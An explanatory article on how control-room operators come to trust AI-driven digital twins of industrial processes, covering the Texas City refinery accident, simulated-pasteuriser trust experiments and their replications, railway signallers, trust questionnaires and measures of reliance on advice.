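# Operator trust in AI-driven digital twins of industrial processes, and the usability of their interfaces

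## What is a digital twin of an industrial process, and what does its operator do?

A digital twin of an industrial process is a computer model of a particular plant, or of one unit in it, that uses live data from the plant to predict what the process will do. The operator supervises the process from the control room and intervenes when it deviates. Some twins only display their predictions, others recommend actions to the operator, and a few change the process themselves. Engineers have built twins, or models meant to become twins, for pulp mills, wastewater treatment plants and drug factories. Many of these models now use machine learning on plant records, while older ones use equations that engineers wrote.

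Any such model is sometimes wrong, so the operator has to judge which advice to follow rather than accept or ignore all of it. This takes experience with both the process and the model, and screens that show enough about each quickly enough to be useful.

### The plant and its control room

Process plants mix, heat, separate and react materials that flow or pour, such as crude oil, pulp or milk. Some work in batches and others run continuously. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and a distributed control system (the network of computers that runs routine control) compares each measurement with a set point, the value the operator has asked for. If the two differ, the system moves a valve or adjusts a heater until they agree. *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (Kluge, 2014) gives the example of a blast furnace, where the operator sets the temperature and an automatic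 loop supplies the energy to reach it. Operators therefore make few adjustments by hand. They decide what the process should do and monitor whether it does it.

Operators watch the process from a distance. A typical desk has three or four screens of schematics, trend curves and bar charts, which together with the alarms and controls make up the human-machine interface (HMI). Those screens may give access to a thousand detailed displays, and operators can lose track of where they are among them, a problem researchers call the keyhole effect. Colleagues make up for some of these limits. Kluge describes a refinery shift as having a shift leader, one console operator and two to five field operators, who walk the plant and check, among other things, whether the sensors are right.

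During routine operation the job is quiet. The operator monitors the process, makes small adjustments to set points, tests backup equipment, keeps the log and briefs the next shift. The job is hard because one change to the process has several effects, some unwanted, and an action may show no result for minutes. Start-ups and shutdowns are rarer and busier. They have written procedures but require much more manual work, using skills the operator may not have practised for a long time. In a serious upset there may be no procedure that fits. The operator then has to find the cause while containing the damage, and decide whether to shut down, which is usually safe but always expensive.

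Upsets also bring alarms. When a measurement crosses a limit, the control system sounds a buzzer and lights a warning. Because the parts of a plant depend on one another, a fault in one part soon pushes measurements in others over their limits too. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear power plant could make 500 warning indicators change state in the first minute and more than 800 in the first two. *Ensuring effective decision support in a crisis*, a page by the control-system supplier Yokogawa, quotes an official accident report on two operators who faced 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before an explosion. At times that morning they did nothing but acknowledge alarms. Good advice would help operators most at such moments, when they have the least time to check whether it is good.

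### What makes a model a twin

The engineer Michael Grieves introduced the idea in the early 2000s, while teaching how manufacturers manage a product from design to disposal. *The Need for a Symbiotic Interface for a Digital Twin* (Palmer, Goh and colleagues, 2023) lists the three parts of his version as the real product, the virtual product and the data connection between them. The paper also quotes a draft international standard that emphasizes the connection, which must let the physical and digital states converge "at an appropriate rate of synchronization".

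One example is a digital twin of the bleaching stage in a pulp mill. Pulp from cooked wood chips is brown because it still contains lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres. Bleaching brightens the pulp by removing or modifying the lignin, as the operations research society INFORMS (2005) explains in an account of a Swedish mill. The physical part of the twin is the bleaching tower with its pumps and chemical lines. The model predicts how bright the pulp will be when it leaves the tower. The data link carries measurements to the model and brings back a forecast and a suggested chemical dose.

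Suppose the mill's target brightness is 88 percent. The twin forecasts that the pulp now entering the tower will leave in two hours at 86 percent, and recommends increasing the dose of chlorine dioxide, the bleaching chemical, by a tenth. The operator can accept the recommended dose, change it or leave the current dose in place, but will not see the result for two hours. The numbers in this example are invented. ANDRITZ's *Bleaching Digital Twin*, a supplier's product page, describes a twin that optimises set points and checks the health of instruments, and names the control-room operator as its user.

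The link between a process and its twin varies in how up to date it is. Srinivas (2026), in slides on a twin for a whole pulp mill, lists the plant's data archive, online quality meters and laboratory results among its inputs. These arrive at very different speeds. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, a review by Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), reports that laboratory results in drug manufacturing can take hours or even days. Engineers fill the gap with soft sensors, small models that use instrument readings to estimate a quantity nobody can measure in time. A value that looks like a measurement on the operator's screen may therefore be an estimate.

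Shahab and colleagues sort twins into three types by stage of development:

- A **prototype** exists before the equipment does. Engineers could use one to choose the size of a bleaching tower that nobody has built yet.
- An **instance** runs alongside one existing piece of equipment and receives its sensor data.
- An **aggregate** links several instances, for example those for cooking, washing and bleaching, so that they share data across the mill.

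Definitions differ on whether the prototype is a digital twin. Shahab and colleagues count it as one because they require only that a model be intended to correspond to a physical thing one day. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026), in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, use a stricter definition. They call a model that people update by hand a digital model, and one that receives live data without sending anything back a digital shadow. Only a model that exchanges data automatically in both directions is a twin. By that definition, the bleaching model is a shadow as long as it only advises, because the operator decides whether to act on its advice. For an operator on shift, the live data matter more than whether the model can act on the plant automatically, because without them it could not forecast how the tower will behave that afternoon.

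Many systems called digital twins have no live link to the process. Shahab and colleagues reviewed the published work on drug manufacturing and found mostly prototypes. They complain that loose use of the term leads buyers to expect functions that the software lacks. Some developers use the term carefully. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a simulator learned from plant data as something usable inside a twin, "not as a deployed digital twin". A finding about trust in "digital twins" may therefore come from people who never worked with a model of a running plant.

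### What is inside the model

A mechanistic model consists of equations from physics and chemistry. For the bleaching tower, these would state how fast chlorine dioxide reacts with lignin at a given temperature, and that whatever flows in must either flow out or accumulate. A data-driven model is a formula fitted to records of past operation. *MATLAB-empowered brightness defect prediction system in pulp processing bleaching stage* (Michael, Al Fath and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model for a real bleaching line, relating the gain in brightness to temperature, chemical flow, time in the tower, acidity and inlet pressure.

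Fitting formulas to data in this way is an old practice, and few people would call the simpler formulas AI. Machine learning is used when the formula is too flexible for anyone to write out in advance. A neural network, for example, has many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from the data. Such networks can forecast the process, estimate the readings of a missing sensor or detect faults. A twin is "AI-driven" when a learned model of this sort makes its predictions or recommendations.

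Hybrid models combine the two approaches, typically by keeping the balance equations and using a neural network to estimate poorly known reaction rates. Shahab and colleagues report a case from antibody production in which researchers trained models on low-yield runs and tested them on high-yield runs. The hybrid model's error grew by 5–10%, while the error of purely data-driven models grew by 50–80%.

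For detecting faults, however, the same review finds that mechanistic models often raise more false alarms and miss more faults than data-driven ones, because no set of equations matches a real plant exactly. But an engineer can more easily find the reason for a mechanistic model's forecast. If the bleaching forecast is low, the engineer can trace it to a cold tower or to too little chemical for the lignin coming in, which is not possible when a neural network gives the same forecast. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) describes the resulting difficulty for operators, who cannot inspect how the planned action, the state of the plant and outside disturbances combined to make the simulator approve their plan.

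### Monitoring, advising and acting

A mill could use the same bleaching twin in three ways. In monitoring, the twin displays the present and forecast brightness and perhaps warns of a drift, and the operator works out what to do. In advising, it also recommends a dose. Software that recommends a diagnosis or an action but leaves the decision to a person is a decision-support system, and the recommendation need not be a single number. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* proposes a workflow in which an engineer picks a recent stretch of plant data and a few candidate control plans. The simulator runs each plan under the same forecast of outside conditions, and the engineer compares the predicted levels of ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen before anyone changes anything at the plant.

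In closed-loop operation, the software changes the dose without anyone approving each change. Plants did this long before the term "digital twin" became common, using advanced process control. Its best-known form, model predictive control, forecasts the process over the coming minutes or hours, computes the series of adjustments that best meets the targets, makes the first one, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

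Two accounts from the supplier ABB show how much practice can differ between mills. *Automating grade transitions in a high complexity kraft mill* describes a European mill with 15 grades of pulp, each with up to 20 recipe settings, where operators for years changed temperatures and chemical doses by hand, at intervals based on fixed time estimates. At the Värö mill in Sweden, the bleaching plant can run automatically under the operator's supervision, with predictions of what the process will do next. *Sodra cell boosts pulp production* quotes a department manager there who credits the system with steadier brightness. ABB sold both systems, so its accounts are better evidence of what mills install than of how well the systems work.

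An operator who receives advice judges one dose at a time, but in a closed loop the operator decides whether to leave the controller on, and may face that decision only when something already looks odd. Operators used to simple loops, each with one measurement and one valve, find it hard to follow a controller that moves several things at once, and Shahab and colleagues note that some switch it off for that reason. Plant rules determine who may override whom as much as the software does.

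### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is observable behavior, such as entering the recommended dose or leaving the controller on. The two often go together, but not always. During an alarm flood, an operator may take advice they distrust because checking it would take too long. Another may trust the twin but still dose by hand because the shift leader insists on it.

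Trustworthiness is a property of the system, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Lam and colleagues tie it to the engineering notion of dependability, the ability to deliver correct and predictable service in both normal and exceptional conditions. They also point out that a system can be trustworthy for one task and not for another. For example, over its full forecast period, the wastewater simulator beat the crude assumption that nothing will change for ammonium, nitrate and oxygen, but not for nitrous oxide or suspended solids. An operator would have good reason to use its ammonium forecast and little reason to use its nitrous oxide forecast, though the same program produces both and they could well appear on the same screen.

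Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. According to Shahab and colleagues, operators misuse automation when they trust it beyond its capability, and leave it unused when they trust it too little. A single recommendation from the bleaching twin has four possible outcomes.

| | The operator follows the advice | The operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
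| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: the pulp reaches the target | Under-reliance: the pulp comes out too dark, or the mill spends more chemical than it needs |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: for example, a dirty brightness sensor reads low, the twin recommends more chemical, and the mill wastes it | Appropriate rejection: the operator notices the dirty sensor and keeps the old dose |

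One good outcome is little evidence that an operator's trust is well calibrated. If the twin is right 95 times in 100, an operator who accepts all its advice will also be right 95 times, but will catch none of the five errors. Those errors may well come during process upsets, when conditions differ most from the data the model learned from. More trust is therefore not in itself an improvement. An interface that makes operators accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice has raised their trust without calibrating it.

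### The level reading at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. A faulty instrument and a poor display misled the operator, though neither AI nor a digital twin was involved. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) shows how reasonable it can seem to rely on a wrong reading.

The crew was restarting a unit after maintenance and filling a 170-foot distillation tower. Its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The procedure called for a reading of 50 percent, but crews usually filled the tower well beyond that because the level tended to drop during start-up and too little liquid could shut down the furnace. That morning the displayed level was 97 percent and then slowly declined. The control board operator expected the level to decline as the tower heated up, and believed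 the reading.

The valve that should have let liquid out of the bottom was closed after a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full. Liquid flowed in for more than three hours while none came out. At 1:04 p.m., about sixteen minutes before the explosion, the display showed 78 percent, a height of about 7.9 feet, when the actual level was 158 feet.

The instrument's calibration did not match the density of the hot liquid in the tower. Each check that might have exposed the error also failed. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded during the night, but worn parts had jammed it, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level was falling. The other alarm depended on the same faulty instrument and had been on since the night shift, as it normally was during start-ups. The sight glass, a window for seeing the level directly, had been too dirty to use for years.

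At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day flowing into the tower and 4,100 flowing out, though the outflow reading was false. Even with that error, subtracting the outflow from the inflow would have shown that the tower was filling at nearly 16,000 barrels a day. But the two flows were on different screens, and the system did not calculate the difference.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warns against attributing the accident only to the operator's mistake. Supervisors knew that the level instrument needed repair and started the unit anyway. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was running three units alone. BP estimated that this job took 10.5 hours of work per shift in normal conditions. Years of cost-cutting had reduced training and staffing.

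A digital twin might not have helped. If it had taken the level from the same instrument without checking it against anything else, it would have started from a false value and produced a confident forecast. A model that tracked the liquid flowing in and out could have exposed the error, but so could a single plain screen showing both flows and the difference between them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already recommended such displays, with a process overview and, where appropriate, a material balance, after the 1994 explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, where operators had also lacked both.

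## How does an operator come to trust or distrust automation?

Operators come to trust automation mostly by watching it work, and when it fails, they lose trust faster than they gain it. Whether they take over also depends on how well they think they could do the job by hand. Much of the evidence comes from one simulated milk pasteuriser, which Neville Moray's group at the University of Toronto used in the 1980s and other researchers have since rebuilt. Its automation was a simple controller, not a learned model, and many of the people who ran it were students.

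### The simulated milk plant

In the simulation, raw milk flows into a vat and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) describes the participant's job as producing as much pasteurised milk as possible. The participant can switch between typing in a pump rate and leaving the pump to an automatic controller. Researchers can therefore use the time spent in automatic mode as a measure of reliance and compare it with what the participant says about trust.

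John Lee and Moray ran a well-known experiment on trust in automation in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to manual or automatic control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) adds that the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another.

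Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed. It then partly recovered, even though the fault continued.

Dekarske and colleagues caution that some participants may simply have based these ratings on how well the plant was running, because the instructions told them to assess "the plant's performance" by its predictability, its dependability, and their faith and trust in it.

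### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. It predicts trust in one trial from trust in the trial before, the plant's output and any fault:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number. The coefficient φ₁ sets how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. A₁ is the effect of the plant's performance in the current trial, and A₂, which is negative, is the effect of a fault. The coefficients φ₂ and φ₃ adjust for performance and faults in the previous trial, and a(t) is random variation.

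Suppose, using invented numbers, that φ₁ is 0.5, A₂ is −2 and φ₃ is zero. If a pump fails once and then works properly, and output stays the same, trust is two points lower in that trial than it would have been without the fault, one point lower in the next and half a point lower in the one after. The separate term for performance matters when a fault persists. Participants who learn to work around a bad pump produce more milk, so predicted trust can rise even though the fault remains.

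Only the last one or two experiences enter the model's equation directly, but older ones still affect trust through the trust that carries over from trial to trial. This is why a single fault in the example still has an effect two trials later. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, take the model to mean that only the last one or two experiences affect trust, which is true only of direct effects.

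A weakness of the equation is that an extra litre of milk raises trust by exactly as much as a missing litre lowers it, which is not how people respond. Yang and colleagues asked 75 adults, with an average age of 23, to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. Each participant answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, answered again, learned whether the final answer was right and then rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Its errors lowered trust by more than its successes raised it.

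The size of the change also depended on whether the participant's own answers were right. Trust fell more after a wrong recommendation if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and rose more after a right one if the participant's first answer had been wrong. So an operator who follows a bad dose recommendation from the bleaching twin may lose more trust in it than a colleague who rejects the same recommendation.

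*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) models trust with several linear equations and switches between them, so that trust can follow one rule when it falls and another when it rises. Each supervisor has a separate set of coefficients.

In all these experiments, the participants soon found out how well the automation had done. The bleaching operator has to wait two hours to find out, and by then the incoming pulp may have changed or somebody may have adjusted the temperature. If the pulp comes out too dark, the operator cannot easily tell whether the twin's advice was the cause. An equation fitted to short trials with immediate results may therefore predict poorly how trust changes over a month of shifts.

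### Trust against self-confidence

Two people who trust a controller equally may still use it differently if one is more confident in their own manual control. John Lee studied this in his 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which reports four experiments on the pasteuriser. He and Moray published a paper under the same title in 1994. Participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. These ratings, together with each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control, accounted for 60.9 to 86.5% of the variation in how much participants used automatic control. A further experiment with different faults gave a similar result, and the personal leanings matched people's general attitudes to automation.

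Operators generally use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the bleaching twin at six out of ten. One rates their confidence in their own dosing at eight and doses by hand, while the other rates theirs at three and leaves the twin in control. Someone who looked only at their behavior would wrongly conclude that the second operator trusted the twin more.

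The same comparison can lead people to use automation that they know to be unreliable. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) note in *Understanding Is Key* that participants in the pasteuriser studies turned to the automatic controls when they could no longer manage the plant by hand, for example during faults. An inexperienced operator who accepts every recommendation may likewise not trust the twin much. Training in manual control might change that operator's reliance on the twin more than a better model would.

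It is less clear what raises and lowers self-confidence. Kelly and colleagues conclude from the pasteuriser work that system faults reduce trust, while accidents that operators experience reduce their self-confidence. But *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), which also used a simulated process plant, found that automation faults affected both. Kelly and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference depends on how easily operators can separate their own effect on the plant from the automation's. When an operator adjusts a twin's recommended dose before entering it, these effects are hard to separate, so a bad batch could well reduce both trust and self-confidence.

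Lewandowsky and colleagues replaced the automation with a human partner in some trials. People still handed over more work when they trusted the partner more, but the link was weaker than with automation.

### Predictability, dependability and faith

Moray's student Bonnie Muir wanted to know what people mean when they say that they trust a machine. Muir borrowed a theory about couples. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had proposed in 1985 that trust in a partner develops through three stages, and Muir applied these to machines:

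- **Predictability** is how consistently the machine behaves, so that the operator can tell what it will do next.
- **Dependability** is how far the operator can count on the machine as a whole to do its job.
- **Faith** is the expectation that it will also cope with situations it has not yet met, such as a grade of pulp that the mill has never made before.

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two pasteuriser experiments that checked whether ratings of predictability, dependability or faith best predicted overall trust at different stages. Faith was the best predictor at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability. Newcomers seemed to trust the machine on faith at first and look for evidence later. Muir had expected the opposite order, with faith becoming the basis of trust only after long experience.

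This surprising result became widely cited, but the experiments' other findings matter more in a control room. Participants' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Participants used the automation they trusted and monitored it less.

Distrust also spread from one function of a component to another, but not between independent components. When a pump's display was wrong, participants trusted the pump's control less too, although the control worked perfectly. Their trust in other, independent components did not change. An operator may see a digital twin's forecasts as functions of one component, since they come from one program. If so, a visibly bad forecast of brightness could somewhat reduce the operator's trust in the twin's forecast of chemical use.

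### The replications

Jieun Lee rebuilt the pasteuriser and repeated the experiment in Japan with twelve male students, more than the original had. They trained for at least eight sessions and then ran nine versions of the plant. The pump delivered exactly what the participant had asked for, 10% more, or an amount that varied at random, and its display was accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong. Three of the twelve let the plant crash, which left nine to analyse.

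In a replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*, published as an article in 2021, Lee and colleagues found that dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points they examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to the end of the experiment. Dependability explained 86 to 92% of the variance in overall trust, while faith explained 26 to 69%. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists the replication as a failure to reproduce the original.

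Nine participants are few for such an analysis, and the wording of the questions favored dependability. The dependability question asked how far participants could count on the pump to do its job, and the overall trust question asked how far they trusted it. These questions are nearly the same, so the agreement between the answers is unsurprising.

The participants also left the pump in automatic mode more than those in the original 1996 experiments did, 63.9% of the time against 11.67%. Lee suggests that people have grown used to automation since the 1980s, or that the students found manual control hard and had little confidence in it. Participants differed sharply, with three using only manual control and three using only automatic. Lee did not have all the original settings and ran the pump at 20 litres a second, whereas the original display showed 80. This may have made the faults harder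 to see. Nine of the twelve participants noticed that something was wrong but could not tell errors in the control from errors in the display.

Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, tried twice more to replicate the original study, the second time with engineering students like those in the original. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. This order matches neither the one Muir expected nor the one Muir and Moray found.

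The claim that trust starts from faith has therefore failed in three experiments, though Jieun Lee worked on all of them and all used the same kind of plant. The link between trust and use has held up better, but it was modest in Lee's replication, where trust and time in automatic mode had a correlation of 0.31. Visible errors still lowered trust, which averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one. Faults in the pump's control had no clear effect of their own, so participants may have judged the pump largely by what its display showed.

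### What trust is about and where it comes from

The field usually defines trust as an attitude, following *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The review opens with cases of too little trust and too much. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them, while the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground.

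Lee and See replaced Muir's three dimensions with three kinds of information that trust can be based on. The examples here apply them to the bleaching twin.

| Basis | What it concerns | An operator's reason for trust or distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | What the automation does, and how reliably | "Its forecasts were within one point of the laboratory result all week." |
| **Process** | How it works, and whether that suits the situation | "It allows for the temperature of the tower, so I see why it wants more chemical." |
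| **Purpose** | What its designers built it for, and whether that fits the operator's goals | "They tuned it to save chemical, and I have to hit the brightness target." |

Researchers usually pair Lee and See's performance with Muir's predictability, process with dependability, and purpose with faith. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) also links process to how well people understand the system. These terms correspond only loosely. Dependability covers whether a pump will do its job, for example, which sounds more like performance than process, so a finding about dependability does not fit exactly into Lee and See's terms.

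The distinction is useful because an operator can have one kind of information without the others. An operator who has seen a month of good forecasts knows about the twin's performance, but has little idea whether the forecasts will stay accurate when the mill switches to a different wood. Knowing how the twin works would help, for instance knowing that its training data contained no such wood.

Lee and See also describe two ways trust can be too coarse. Trust has poor resolution if it hardly changes when the automation's capability changes a lot. It has low specificity if the operator trusts or distrusts the whole system when only some of its functions deserve it. Operators need high specificity when using the wastewater simulator, which forecast ammonium well and nitrous oxide badly. The spread of distrust from a pump's display to its control is an example of low specificity.

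Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk, mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, either from its reputation before use or from its behavior in use. The pasteuriser experiments mostly manipulated learned trust, by making pumps fail. The personal leanings in John Lee's data look more like dispositional trust, and changing the interface is unlikely to remove them.

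### Signallers with a real system

Balfe and colleagues went to four British signalling centres to see whether the laboratory findings hold for professionals. The signallers work with Automatic Route Setting, software that uses the timetable to set train routes and decides which late train goes first. It does not show which route it will set next. A signaller who disagrees with it can set a route before the software does, switch it off for one stretch of track, or switch it off entirely, which signallers rarely do. Like process operators, signallers mostly supervise and sometimes step in.

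The researchers watched 21 signallers for 90 minutes at a time, noting every five seconds what each was doing, and then asked them how far they agreed with 19 statements. All the signallers were men with at least five years' experience of the system. On average they spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening. But time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and signallers at the same desk with nearly the same trains behaved very differently.

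Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they trusted the system, which fits the pasteuriser results. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups differed more clearly on understanding than on competence, the quality that had mattered most to Muir and Moray's participants.

These results may be compatible. The experimenters varied how well the pasteuriser's pump worked, so trust could follow its competence. The railway software was reliable for everyone, so competence could explain little of the difference in trust between signallers. Operators' trust in a twin that makes frequent errors may depend mainly on its accuracy, and their understanding of it may matter more once it has become dependable.

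In the laboratory, pasteuriser users watched automation more closely when they distrusted it, but signallers who monitored a lot trusted their system no less than those who monitored little. No signaller stayed away from the desk for as long as three minutes. Watching the trains is part of a signaller's job whether or not they trust the software, and the same is probably true of a control-room operator watching a process.

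The evidence is thin, however. The comparison of high and low intervention rested on 13 people. Balfe and colleagues tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity and found nine differences, where about three would be expected by chance. Intervening less may also lead to understanding, rather than the reverse, because a signaller who rarely intervenes sees more of what the system would do. One answer suggests that general goodwill toward the software influenced the others. The signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that it gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it does not show anyone its next route.

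### Trust without hands-on experience

Operators often form an opinion of a system before they use it, from a supplier's demonstration or from colleagues on another shift. Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026), in *Remotely seeing is believing*, tested whether watching a system without operating it is enough to change trust. They showed about 80 people videos of cyber-physical systems (machines under the control of networked computers), such as self-driving cars and power plants, working well or badly. The viewers answered questions about trust before and after the videos. While watching, they pressed buttons to show their reactions and wrote in a shared chat.

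Seeing a system do well or badly was enough to change the viewers' trust in it. The pasteuriser experiments could not have shown this, because their participants were always running the plant. But the viewers could read one another's reactions, and those reactions may have caused some of the change. The viewers also had no manual skill to compare with the automation's performance and nothing to lose if it failed, so we can infer little from their answers about whether they would have relied on it.

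The practical concern for a mill is that a supplier who chooses the clips can show operators five good forecasts and so raise their trust in a twin that is wrong one time in three.

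## How is the calibration of trust measured?

To judge calibration, researchers need both a trust score and a record of how well the twin performed on the same task over the same period. Suppose a supplier's demonstration raises operators' average trust in the bleaching twin from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The increase probably improves calibration if the twin is right 98 times in 100, but probably worsens it if the twin is wrong one time in three.

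Comparing the two is awkward because they have different units. A trust score of 6 out of 7 does not mean that the operator expects the twin to be right 86% of the time. Researchers can vary a system's reliability and check whether trust rises and falls with it, but trust could follow reliability closely and still be too high throughout. They can also ask for an estimate in the same units as the record, such as how many of the twin's last 50 forecasts came within a point of the laboratory result. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used this method for people's confidence in themselves, comparing how many decisions participants thought they had got right with the actual number. A further option is to ignore attitudes and look at which advice people follow. (Engineers also use "calibration" for whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which is a separate question.)

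### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force. People rate 12 statements, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the distrustful statements and average all 12.

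The scale has known weaknesses, some of which come from how it was built. Its developers collected words that people associate with trust and sorted them into clusters, but the finished scale consists of whole statements. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, point out that the developers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and may never have tested the statements.

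The twelve-item scale also treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), people's answers fell into two groups instead, roughly one for trust and one for distrust. An operator could trust the twin's forecasts and still suspect that its designers tuned it to save chemicals. Averaging the twelve ratings would give this operator a middling score, similar to that of a colleague with no strong opinion.

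The original scale also skews answers towards the positive, as Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (2019). This matters more for calibration than for most uses of the scale. The bias largely cancels out when researchers only compare two interfaces, because it affects both scores, but it can look like over-trust when they compare a score with the system's reliability.

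McGrath and colleagues still consider the scale valid for AI. In each of their first two studies, 270 people recruited online read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. Some read that the system performed well or acted with integrity, and others read the opposite. Trust scores differed strongly between these groups and predicted whether people said they would follow the system's advice. But nobody used a system, so the studies link trust to intentions rather than reliance. McGrath and colleagues also tested a three-item version, which would suit a control room better because an operator could answer it several times in a shift.

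A newer questionnaire by Moritz Körber has a confusingly similar name, Trust in Automation (TiA). The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 items. Some concern the system's performance ("The system works reliably"), how well the user can follow what it is doing ("The system state was always clear to me"), or its makers ("The developers are trustworthy"). These match Lee and See's performance, process and purpose fairly well.

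Other items are about the operator. "I already know similar systems" describes experience, and "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems" describes a general attitude. An average of all 19 items would therefore differ between operators even if they thought the same of the twin. Only the items about the system's performance can be compared directly with its record, so researchers measuring calibration should report them separately.

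Many researchers use neither questionnaire. McGrath and colleagues cite a review that found 30 different scales and many single questions that researchers had made up for one experiment. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) concludes that trust measures often lack objectivity, reliability and validity. "Trust scores" from different studies are therefore rarely comparable.

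### Asking people whether their trust is calibrated

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, measured trust calibration by self-report. The survey covered 342 AI users in South Korea, mostly young and frequent users. Each chose one AI system they knew and rated, among other things, whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. Rehman makes clear that these ratings reflect only the users' own beliefs. The survey did not measure any system's performance or record which system each person had in mind, so it cannot show whether their trust was well calibrated.

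Survey respondents who trusted their system more were also more likely to consider their trust well calibrated, with a correlation of 0.63. People with good reasons for their trust would answer this way, but so would people who trust too much without knowing it, such as operators who have never noticed the twin's errors. Rehman acknowledges that the survey cannot distinguish between these two groups.

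### Two scores for reliance

Behavior is easier to compare with performance, because each piece of advice is right or wrong and the person either follows it or does not. The obvious measure is how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that this measure is flawed, because a person who agrees with right advice may have recognized that it was right or may have reached the same answer without it.

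To separate these cases, experimenters ask for a decision before they show the advice and then ask again afterwards. They can then calculate two scores from the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
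- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person held firm, among those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it would score the reverse.

Suppose a bleaching operator judges in 100 cases whether the pulp now in the tower will miss its brightness target, first alone and then again after seeing the twin's answer. The twin is right in 80 cases, and the operator's first answer is right in 70.

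| First answers | Cases | What the operator does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | Keeps the answer | 56 |
| Only the twin right | 24 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
| Only the operator right | 14 | Holds firm in 7 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 6 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **81** |

Relative AI reliance is 18/24 = 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 7/14 = 0.50. The final accuracy is 81%, assuming that the operator changes nothing when the AI agrees. The best possible accuracy is 94%, because the operator, the AI or both were right at first in 94 cases. The operator loses six of the 13 points between these figures by rejecting correct advice and seven by accepting incorrect advice.

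The simpler measure gives a higher score, 92.5%, because this operator ends up agreeing with the twin in 74 of the 80 cases where the twin is right. But in 56 of those 74, the operator already had the right answer, so the advice made no difference.

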